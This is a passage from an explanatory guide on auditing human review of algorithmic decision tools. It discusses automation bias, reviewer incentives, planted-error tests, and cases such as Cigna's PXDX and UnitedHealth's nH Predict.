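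The Kentucky data also show that a high override rate can mislead. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31% to about 46%, so judges still departed from the recommendation in roughly half of these cases. An auditor who saw only the override rate might conclude that judges were ignoring the recommendation, although it had changed about one decision in seven.

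Changing the decision does not always change what happens to the person. A defendant who can pay money bail goes home, as does one released without it. The American Constitution Society brief found that the reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no impact on incarceration rates. An auditor should therefore record both the decision and its consequence, such as nights in jail or months without benefits.

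### Planting errors and recording time

The comparison at a threshold shows how strongly a recommendation influences reviewers, but not whether they would notice a wrong one. The office can test this by putting claims with known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. It might copy closed files, change the names, attach the wrong recommendation and block any letters from going out. Some files should contain a wrongful refusal, such as one based on last year's income, and others a problem that the tool failed to flag.

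The queue also needs test files with correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 60 planted errors and wrongly override 3 of 60 correct recommendations, giving a detection rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If the tool is right in 98% of the month's 12,000 claims, reviewers with those rates would catch 96 of the 240 real errors but wrongly override 588 of the 11,760 correct recommendations.

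These estimates can be checked against the log. If the log shows 12 overrides a month and the test implies 684, reviewers behave differently with test files than with real ones. Perhaps the planted errors were too obvious, or the reviewers recognised the copies. Errors the tool has made are better test material than invented ones, and they should be rare enough in the queue that reviewers don't start looking for them. Small tests leave a wide margin of error. If reviewers miss all of 60 planted errors, their true detection rate could still be as high as about 5%.

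The EDPS recommends regularly introducing such anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, where this does not harm their performance or affect individuals. Planted errors can also help keep reviewers attentive, but this complicates the measurement, since reviewers who expect a test may work more carefully than usual.

Recording how long a review takes is less work, because the software can supply most of the information. The office can log when a reviewer opens a claim, which documents she looks at and when she signs. If reading a file takes at least two minutes and she signs after 15 seconds, she has not reviewed it. A long time is much weaker evidence that she did, since she may have answered the telephone with the claim open.

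The checklist suggests measuring operators' average reaction time, but an average can hide the cases that matter. In the benefits office, a reviewer could spend one minute on each of 90 claims and 36 minutes on each of the other ten, and still average four and a half minutes per claim. The office should look at the whole distribution of times, and separately at the times for recommended refusals. It can also compare times in the blind sample with those in ordinary work. If reviewers need six minutes for a claim without the recommendation and 40 seconds with it, they have probably stopped examining most of the file. But they might have found a quicker way to check it, so the office should also look at which documents they opened.

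### When nobody knows the right answer

The benefits office can often find the right answer by checking a payslip against the income limit. In other settings, the decision prevents anyone from finding out what the right answer was. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and a judge cannot find out whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court.

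Even a precise override rate for RisCanvi or VioGén, two Spanish risk-assessment tools, could not show whether officials were right to follow the tool. Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, but nobody can observe what a prisoner who stays inside would have done on release. VioGén helps police assess whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner is in danger of further attacks. If officers protect a woman rated as high risk and no attack follows, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

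Researchers can still measure influence in these settings, because they don't need the right answer to count how many dissents disappear, measure a jump at a threshold or time a review. The limit on how much reviewers can change accuracy also holds. In the worked example, reviewers who see the recommendation depart from it in 10 of 1,000 claims, so their decisions can be at most one percentage point more or less accurate than the tool's.

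To measure accuracy, the office needs a substitute for the correct decision. It could ask three experienced officials to judge the disputed files separately, with all the documents and enough time, and without seeing what the tool or the reviewer had decided. If they often disagree, their majority view is a weak standard. Where the rules leave room for discretion, as in cases of hardship, the officials should say whether each decision was defensible, because both may be. Successful appeals are a poorer substitute because they reveal errors only among people who appealed, and people whose claims the office wrongly approved have no reason to appeal.

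The panel may not have to settle every file. In the worked example, if the tool was wrong in fewer than 70 of the 150 disputes, showing reviewers the recommendation reduced errors, even if all 10 remaining dissents were mistakes. If it was wrong in more than 80, showing them the recommendation increased errors, even if all 10 were correct. The office would need a more exact count only if the panel's estimate fell between 70 and 80.

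## Finding out why reviewers follow the recommendation

In the benefits office's blind test, reviewers caught 60 of the tool's errors in 1,000 claims when they couldn't see its recommendation, but only 6 in a comparable 1,000 when they could. To catch the other 54, the office has to know why reviewers accepted them. Some reviewers may know that a refusal is wrong but have no authority to change it, which training won't fix. Others may never have seen the payslip, and they would still miss the error if they had more authority.

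The usual causes are missing information, lack of expertise, trust in the machine, lack of authority and unequal blame. In the blind test, both groups of claims came with the same documents and went to the same reviewers, so missing information and lack of expertise cannot by themselves explain errors that reviewers caught when working blind. Those two causes are more likely to explain errors that reviewers make with or without the tool. Such errors are among the 850 claims on which blind reviewers and the tool agreed, so the office should also send a sample of those claims to its panel of experienced officials.

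### Missing information

If claimants win their objections by sending documents that the office already held in another system, the reviewers probably lacked information. The office can check this by adding the missing document to a sample of old claims and leaving the recommendation on the screen. If reviewers then override the recommendation, the document was what they needed. Interviewers can usefully ask a reviewer what she would have needed to see to reverse a particular refusal, and whether she could have opened it.

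Reviewers may also know too little about the tool. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals who had taken part in an experiment on hiring and lending (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The interviewees complained that they got no feedback on how well they or the AI had performed, and wanted more guidance on when to override it. A reviewer who is never told which of her refusals were wrong can't learn where the tool fails.

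Explaining the tool's output may not fill the gap, because an explanation describes the tool's reasoning and may add nothing about the claim. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Sources can mislead in a similar way. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a language-model assistant that looks up medical literature and cites it. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 dermatology questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

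In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians who thought at least one source supported CORA's answer kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases, while those who saw no support kept theirs in 23 of 25. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support for CORA's. Relying on the sources was also reasonable, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found support and on 65.8% of the others.

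The benefits office could create the same problem by showing last year's tax record next to a recommended refusal. The record would appear to confirm the refusal, but the tool took its income figure from that record.

### Lack of expertise

A reviewer may open the payslip, read it and still sign the wrongful refusal because she doesn't know that the rules are based on current income. The log would then show that she had the right document open long enough to read it, and errors would cluster around particular rules or among newer staff. To check whether this is the reason, an interviewer can give her the file without the score and ask her to decide the case from the rules.

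*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on expertise. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they were told was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that radiologists graded correctly.

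| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right, but a large difference when it was wrong. An office with an accurate tool could therefore staff its review with novices and see little change in its average accuracy. The difference would appear only in claims where the tool errs, so the planted errors described earlier are a better test of expertise. But even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong, so a lack of expertise only partly explains why reviewers follow the recommendation.

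The size of the effect is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, points out that the AI system was simulated and that the results do not apply directly to practice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the experiment also lacked a comparison with radiologists working without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been harder to grade.

Expertise also affects how easily a reviewer can check an output. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, junior trainees and non-specialists more often agree with wrong outputs, and people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify. A reviewer who is unsure of the rules may therefore reach the right answer when working blind but abandon it when she sees that the tool's output differs. The blind test alone would then wrongly suggest that she has enough expertise.

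### Trust in the machine

A reviewer who trusts the tool too much catches an error when the recommendation is hidden, misses the same error when it is shown, and often doesn't open the documents. An interviewer can ask her how many of every 100 recommended refusals she thinks are wrong. If she says one and the expert panel finds ten, she trusts the tool too much.

If her estimate is about right and she still doesn't check, she may be saving effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people could correct an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. Saving effort and trusting the tool can therefore leave the same record of decisions. The benefits office, which requires a written reason only for overrides, could drop that requirement for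 a random sample of claims. Any rise in correct overrides would come from the reduced work, since the reviewers' opinion of the tool would be the same.

Reviewers can also trust a tool when it leaves something unmarked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a newer pilot study, which included the unaided comparison that Dratsch and colleagues lacked. Ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The final analysis covered 60 cases. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the tool. But when the tool marked something harmless, readers correctly cleared the patient more often than they had alone (39% against 21%).

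Eye-tracking in the same study found that readers looked slightly less often at the cancers the tool had missed, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This drop is small compared with the fall in detection, so readers may have looked at many of these cancers without recognising them. Similarly, a reviewer may trust the recommendation too much even if a log shows that they opened the payslip.

Estimates of how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement differ widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 assessments in which pathology experts received AI advice about whether a measure was above or below 25%. The experts switched sides in 67 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The 38 harmful switches are about 7% of all assessments, but that total includes cases where the AI was right and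 so could not have misled the expert.

By contrast, Chanda and colleagues counted only cases in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians gave up the correct answer in 17 of those 48 cases, or 35%. Dividing by all 736 decisions, as the pathology study did, would give 2%. An office that reports the share of errors caused by its tool should say what it divided by, because the share of all claims shows how much harm occurs, while the share of wrong recommendations shows how well reviewers resist them.

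### Reviewers who distrust the tool

Many people follow algorithms too little, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes it as the opposite of automation bias and notes that some people prefer human judgement even when there is clear evidence that the algorithm predicts better.

In one experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make 12 choices, each between two applicants. Some decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had done in an earlier task.

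Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Participants were also no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. The researchers conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

The advice still affected who was chosen. Participants favoured women without AI, neither sex with the fair AI, and men with the generic AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which is true of most single choices but leaves out this shift. A weak influence on each choice can add up to a large effect on a group if it is always in the same direction.

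People may also follow advice selectively. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave participants a prediction about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In a second experiment, participants more readily followed a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the advice again made no significant difference.

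Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found neither automation bias nor selective adherence when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, although summaries sometimes attribute the selective pattern to civil servants. They ran this experiment soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud with the help of an algorithm, and they suggest the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

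Their finding on automation bias also covers only whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert. People could follow both almost every time, and the comparison would show no difference. A recommendation can therefore decide a claimant's case in practice even if reviewers would have accepted the same advice from a senior colleague.

In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. Such officers can correct a bad recommendation that surprises them, but will probably miss one that fits their prejudices. The benefits office can check for this among its reviewers by comparing how often they correct the same kind of error for different groups of claimants.

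Evidence from criminal justice also suggests being careful about assuming that people defer. In their review of judicial decision aids, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign of over-reliance, and report a study in which the influence of the recommendations declined over time. They also summarise two laboratory experiments. In one, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In the other, by Green and Chen (2019), people who saw algorithmic risk scores predicted more accurately than a control group but still did significantly worse than the algorithm, so they can't simply have copied it. Seeing the scores reduced false alarms for both black and white defendants, but affected the two groups differently when the risk was high.

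That review is not systematic and covers mostly American courts. Judges also have secure authority, work in public and hear facts that the tool does not use, so they may find it easier to disagree with it than a reviewer with four and a half minutes for each claim. Frequent disagreement also does not mean that judges know better. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research in which some judges outperformed the algorithm, while others were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although the address was a weak predictor of their risk.

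Studies of language models are similarly mixed. According to *AI Consilium*, physicians in one randomised trial did not reason significantly better with access to GPT-4, although GPT-4 did well on its own, so they cannot have adopted its answers wholesale. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial from 2026, a classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians with the chatbot's help from those of physicians without it. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians did not directly adopt its content. But similar notes on average do not show what physicians did in the few cases where the chatbot was wrong.

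An office therefore shouldn't assume that its reviewers trust the tool. If the blind test shows that the recommendation hardly influences them, the office should check whether they are right when they disagree with it and whether they treat claimants equally.

### Lack of authority

Some reviewers see the error and trust their own judgement but still cannot change the outcome. The records then show a note such as "payslip appears to be below the limit" followed by a signed refusal, or a supervisor repeatedly reversing a reviewer's overrides. ICE supervisors, for example, became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against the tool's recommendation. After a few reversals, officers may stop overriding the tool, so few reversals today would not prove that they have the authority to do so. The office should look at the first months after it introduced the tool, when reviewers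 were still finding out what their managers would accept.

The EDPS gives an example from higher up an organisation. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied, and more expertise would not have given it that power.

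Reviewers can also lack the authority to override a recommendation when no rule forbids it. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. If an auditor asks such a reviewer whether she is free to disagree with the tool, she may honestly answer "yes". It is better to ask when she last disagreed, whose agreement she needed and what happened to the decision.

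### Unequal blame

A reviewer may have full authority and still follow a recommendation she thinks is wrong, because the personal consequences of an error depend on whether she followed the recommendation. Suppose the tool recommends refusing a claim and she wrongly approves it. The log contains her name, the override and her written reason, and her manager can ask why she ignored the tool. If she instead signs a wrongful refusal, she has followed the recommendation, as her colleagues probably would have. The EDPS mentions reviewers' fear that a recommendation they reject will later prove correct.

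A reviewer gains little from being right, whether she follows the recommendation or overrides it. If she overrides it correctly, the claimant receives the benefit and nobody in the office notices. She risks blame only if she overrides it and turns out to be wrong.

A simple calculation shows how strongly this can discourage overrides. Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's own view, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *D* be the blame she expects for wrongly departing from it, and *F* the blame she expects for wrongly following it. Both allow for the chance that nobody discovers the error. Her expected blame is (1 − *p*) × *D* if she overrides and *p* × *F* if she follows. If she cares only about blame, she overrides when

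*p* > *D* / (*D* + *F*)

If both errors bring equal blame, she overrides whenever she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings nine times as much blame, she has to be more than 90% sure. A reviewer who is 80% sure that a refusal is wrong will then sign it, even though she has no automation bias. Real reviewers also care about claimants and doing the job well, so the formula describes only the pressure that blame puts on them.

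The pressure on reviewers may have nothing to do with the tool. An audit may catch a wrongful approval, but a wrongful refusal is discovered only if the claimant objects, so a cautious reviewer would prefer to refuse even without a recommendation. The office can check whether this is the cause by comparing how often reviewers override recommendations to approve and recommendations to refuse. If they freely refuse claims the tool recommended approving but never approve claims it recommended refusing, they are probably afraid of approving. If they rarely override it either way, they may be following the tool to avoid blame.

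That cover may fail in a serious case. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside by crumpling in a crash. Elish argues that the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

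Elish's argument and the idea that a reviewer is safe if she follows the tool can both hold, but at different times. A manager who sees one wrong refusal among thousands accepts the reviewer's explanation that she followed the recommendation. If a newspaper later reports that hundreds of families lost their benefits, people outside the office ask who signed the refusals, and the office can point out that a person made every decision. A reviewer who followed the tool to avoid blame may then be blamed anyway. The everyday risk of blame within the office probably influences her more, because she faces it with each claim.

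Experiments on medical liability give some support to the idea of unequal blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the physician liable if he had accepted the advice than if he had rejected it. When the system had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect him in the same way. In a randomised study, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if an AI system had detected it than if the AI had missed it too.

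These participants judged invented cases, so their answers do not show how courts would rule, and they show even less about how a manager in a benefits office treats staff. To learn about managers, an interviewer can ask reviewers what happened to the last colleague who overrode the tool and was wrong, and to the last one who followed it and was wrong. If everyone remembers only the first case, managers probably blame reviewers more for wrongly overriding the tool than for wrongly following it.

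Accountability can nevertheless make people more careful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and Dratsch told the RSNA, the North American radiology society, that users who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to it. This effect presumably depends on holding people accountable for wrongly agreeing with a recommendation as well as for wrongly disagreeing. At the Croydon visa office, managers had to review only decisions that went against the rating, so an officer could avoid review by agreeing with the rating.

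Lack of authority and unequal blame don't change what a reviewer privately thinks, but too much trust does. The office can therefore distinguish trust from the other two causes by collecting reviewers' private opinions. Suppose reviewers sign another 1,000 comparable claims as usual, with the recommendation visible, and also tell an outside researcher in confidence what they think the right answer is. The tool again makes 60 errors that reviewers would catch without seeing the recommendation. They override 6 and sign the other 54, but privately dispute 40 of those they sign. Lack of authority or unequal blame would then account for about 40 of the 54 lost corrections, and trust or saved effort for most of the other 14.

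## Checking whether optimisation leaves room to intervene

Training, better information and fairer managers could recover some of the 54 corrections that the benefits office loses in every 1,000 claims, but they won't help much if the office has organised the work so that nobody can act on a doubt. Optimisation means choosing thresholds, allocations or workflows to maximise or minimise a stated quantity, such as cost, speed or total benefit. An office that minimises staff cost per claim will count the minutes a reviewer spends checking a correct recommendation as waste, even though she needed them to find out that it was correct.

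### Time

Each of the six reviewers has 140 working hours a month, after subtracting half an hour a day for breaks and telephone calls. Together they have 840 hours, or 4.2 minutes for each of the 12,000 claims.

Suppose a proper review takes 25 minutes, because the reviewer has to read the form and the payslip, apply the income rule and sometimes ask the claimant for a document. The six reviewers could then review 2,016 of the 12,000 claims each month, or 17%. This assumes the other 9,984 take no time. If signing each of those takes a minute, they can properly review only 1,600, or 13%. Reviewers may override any recommendation, but they have time to examine only about one in seven. To review them all, the office would need about 36 reviewers.

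The shortage may have begun with the business case for the tool. If the office bought the tool because the supplier promised that six reviewers could replace 36, and then cut the staff to six, those six can clear 12,000 claims only by signing most of them quickly. The claims will still be cleared, so the tool will appear in the monthly figures to work as promised.

The American health insurer Cigna went much further, according to internal records that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reviewed. Its PXDX system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on the list of conditions for which Cigna accepts a given test or treatment. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and a company doctor signs the denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees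 said that doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files. Every month, Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared.

Cigna's cost estimates explain why it would want so little review. Former executives told ProPublica that processing an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars. That expense used to protect patients with small claims, because Cigna paid many such claims without question. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost, so these denials would save money only if doctors did not review them properly.

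Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the reviews take place after treatment. The Hospitalist reported that when plan members sued, Cigna said it uses technology to verify the coding of standard, low-cost procedures.

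In ProPublica's main example, Cigna sent a letter, signed by a doctor, refusing to pay for a blood test because it was not "medically necessary". That is a medical judgement, whereas a second or so may be enough to check a code against a list. The reporting relies partly on unnamed former employees, and it is unclear how many claims the system approved. The lawsuit continues, and Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reported on 30 October that members had asked a federal court in California to approve a class of 3 million people.

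### Targets that count disagreement as error

A reviewer with plenty of time may still follow the tool if her employer judges her by how closely she does so. The best-known allegation of this kind concerns nH Predict, a tool used by naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. It estimates, among other things, how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital. The tool compares each patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of the insurer in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

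According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers gave clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered says the target dates to 2023 and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee would miss it whenever a patient stayed one extra day. If it applied to an employee's average, she would have slightly more freedom. With 50 patients projected to stay 20 days each, she could exceed the total of 1,000 days by 10 days. One patient who needed 15 extra days would exceed that margin, unless others left early.

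Such a goal counts every difference between a stay and its projection as the employee's error, although sometimes the projection is wrong. It also makes the tool look more accurate than it is, because employees who want to meet the goal will try to make stays match their projections.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anyone's coverage. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company says that about 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. Only physicians can deny it. According to the memorandum, naviHealth has about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company says the coordinators use the tool to plan patients' discharges and to help schedule reviews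 of whether a stay is still necessary, but set the schedule using their own judgement.

If this account is right, the tool could still affect patients through the review dates. On each date, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a physician, who can end the coverage. A patient with a projected stay of 14 days might therefore reach a physician sooner than a similar patient with a projected stay of 30, even if the physician saw neither projection. To test this, an auditor would have to compare patients with similar conditions but different projections.

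The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding does not isolate the effect of nH Predict, because naviHealth took over the reviews in the same month.

Patients and their families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of their claims, but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contractual promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The order of March 2026 requires the company to disclose the tool's development goals and whether anyone designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and physicians,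 but not the source code. These are sensible priorities for any auditor checking whether staff can depart from a tool, because the code would not show what happens to employees who do.

*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the patients until 14 September to submit expert declarations supporting a class action. In August UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the rates it files with regulators, and the patients objected in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that the request came too late. By 29 September, when HEALTH CARE un-covered described the case as moving towards class certification, the court had not decided whether the tool had taken the place of physicians.

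### When one person's correction is another person's loss

Some tools allocate a limited number of places, so a reviewer cannot improve one person's result without changing someone else's. Suppose the benefits office also assigns claimants to training courses. Courses X, Y and Z have one place each, and the tool estimates how much claimants A, B and C would gain from each course.

| Claimant | Course X | Course Y | Course Z |
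|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 6 |

The best of the six ways to fill the places puts A on Y, B on X and C on Z, for a total of 22. A complains that course X would suit her better, and the tool's estimates support her. A reviewer who had only A's file would move her to X, where she gains 1. If C stays on Z, B then has to take Y and loses 5, so the total falls to 18. Sending B to Z and C to Y instead also gives 18.

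The reviewer may still have good reason to object to the result. If the law gave priority to whoever had been unemployed longest, and that was A, she would be entitled to X however much B lost. The office would then have maximised the wrong quantity and would have to redo the allocation for everyone to correct it.

An error in someone else's file could also make the result wrong. If B's gain from course X were really 3 instead of 8, the existing allocation would be worth 17, and moving A to X would raise the total to 18. A's reviewer has no reason to open B's file, and A will probably never see it.

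Before the letters go out, the office can correct B's estimate and run the allocation again. Once B has started course X, helping A means taking the place away from B, who did nothing wrong. With a spare place on X, A and B could both take the course, for a total of 23, but the office would have to pay for a place that might stay empty.

Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts under the 2015 *Buona Scuola* school reform. Teachers it had sent far from home, against their preferences, complained that no official had assessed their individual situations. On 8 April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled in favour of a group of them in judgment no. 2270. The court accepted that algorithms can suit large, standardised procedures. But it was impossible to understand how this one had assigned the posts, and the court held that this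 alone invalidated the procedure. In further judgments that December, the court added that a person must be able to check, confirm or reject an automated decision.

In *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Mike (2026) draws on the Italian litigation, among other cases, and argues that human review is not enough if the reviewer lacks the authority to deviate from the output. When postings depend on one another, the reviewer needs more than authority over one file. An Italian official who rejected one teacher's posting would have had to find her another post, which another teacher might already hold. A teacher who knows the allocation rule can at least show that someone with lower priority received the post she wanted, and an official can verify this without weighing the interests of every teacher in the country.

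The UK's liver offering scheme limits doctors for a better reason. A surgeon who chose which of her patients got a liver would not know the patients elsewhere who would lose it, so her choice could easily do more harm than good. Before March 2018, a transplant centre that received a liver could generally choose which of its patients got it. Now a formula estimates how much longer each patient on the national list would live over the next five years with the liver than without it. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, offers the liver to the patient with the largest estimated gain. That patient's surgeon can decline it, for instance because it is unsuitable, but cannot give it to another of her patients.

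The surgeon also cannot correct a fault in the formula. Because it counts only five years of survival, a 25-year-old who might live for another 40 gets no credit for the last 35, and critics argue that this puts younger patients at a disadvantage. A surgeon could notice the problem in many young patients, but declining offers would not help them. Someone with authority over the formula has to compare results across age groups and change the formula if necessary.

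In England in 2020, the exam grade a pupil could get depended on a quota. After the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, teachers ranked their pupils in each subject. For all but small groups, Ofqual's algorithm then set how many pupils in a school would receive each grade, based mainly on the school's earlier results. If it allowed two A grades in chemistry, the pupil ranked third could not have one, however good she was. Her teacher could have got her an A only by ranking her above someone else.

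The EDPS notes that the algorithm disproportionately affected pupils from disadvantaged backgrounds. In August 2020 the government dropped the quota and gave pupils their teachers' grades where these were higher. One pupil's grade no longer depended on another's, but the share of top grades rose sharply, so grades were less comparable with those of earlier years than they had been under the quota.

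### Learning from accepted recommendations

Optimisation can also remove the evidence that reviewers disagree. Suppose the benefits office uses each year's signed decisions to train the next version of its tool. In one month the tool makes 240 wrong recommendations on 12,000 claims. Reviewers correct 12 of the errors and sign every other recommendation unchanged. If the office treats a signed decision as the right answer, the tool appears right in 11,988 claims, or 99.9%, although its true accuracy is 98%. The next version then learns from the 228 uncorrected errors as if they were correct.

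A manager who sees 99.9% accuracy may conclude that reviewers need even less time. Reviewers with less time will override less often, and the apparent accuracy will rise again. A similar problem would arise if an insurer trained a tool on hospital stays that its staff had kept close to earlier projections. The data would seem to confirm that patients are ready to leave on the projected day.

Training on overrides alone wouldn't solve the problem, because reviewers who see the recommendation override few of the tool's errors, and some of their overrides are wrong. The office needs answers that don't depend on the tool's recommendation, which it can get by repeating the blind test on a small random sample of claims each month. At 25 minutes each, 100 claims would take about 42 hours, or 5% of the reviewers' time. Each record should also note whether the reviewer had seen the recommendation,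 so that nobody mistakes agreement for independent confirmation.

### Advice adjusted to how far people follow it

In *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, Julien Grand-Clément and Jean Pauphilet show how a designer can choose advice that takes into account how often people ignore it. In their basic model, a person follows each recommendation with a fixed probability and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. They show that advice which would be best if people always followed it can lead to worse results than no advice when people follow it only some of the time. They then calculate advice that allows for this and is guaranteed to do at least as well as people's existing practice.

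The difference appears when one step depends on another. Imagine that the benefits tool can recommend paying a claimant provisionally, followed a month later by a recommendation to check her income. This is worth 10 if the reviewer makes the check and 2 if she does not. The tool could instead recommend asking for a payslip before paying anything, which is worth 7. If reviewers always made the later check, provisional payment would be the best advice. But if they make it with probability *p*, its value is

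10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 8*p*

This is greater than 7 only if *p* is above 62.5%. If reviewers make the check half the time, provisional payment is worth 6, and the tool should recommend asking for the payslip first.

This adjustment can protect claimants from a plan that the office will not carry out. But the system then no longer recommends the option that would be best if the reviewer made the later check. A conscientious reviewer who always makes that check receives advice designed for less careful colleagues, and without an explanation she cannot know that provisional payment would have been better for the claims she handles.

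The basic model also treats departures from a recommendation as random, whereas a good reviewer departs from one mainly when it is wrong. If the office estimated a single probability for all its reviewers, the calculation would treat a good reviewer's well-founded objections like forgotten checks. The office should therefore show reviewers both options, their estimated values, and the assumption about follow-up that led to the choice between them.

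### Passing hard cases to a person

Optimisation can also create time for review by choosing which cases reach a person. In "learning to defer", a model decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a human. Its designers set the coverage, the share of cases the model decides without help. At 83.2% coverage, the benefits office would pass 2,016 claims a month to its reviewers, who would have 25 minutes for each. The other 9,984 would go out without a reviewer's signature, so the office could no longer describe them as human decisions, although its six reviewers could not have examined them properly anyway.

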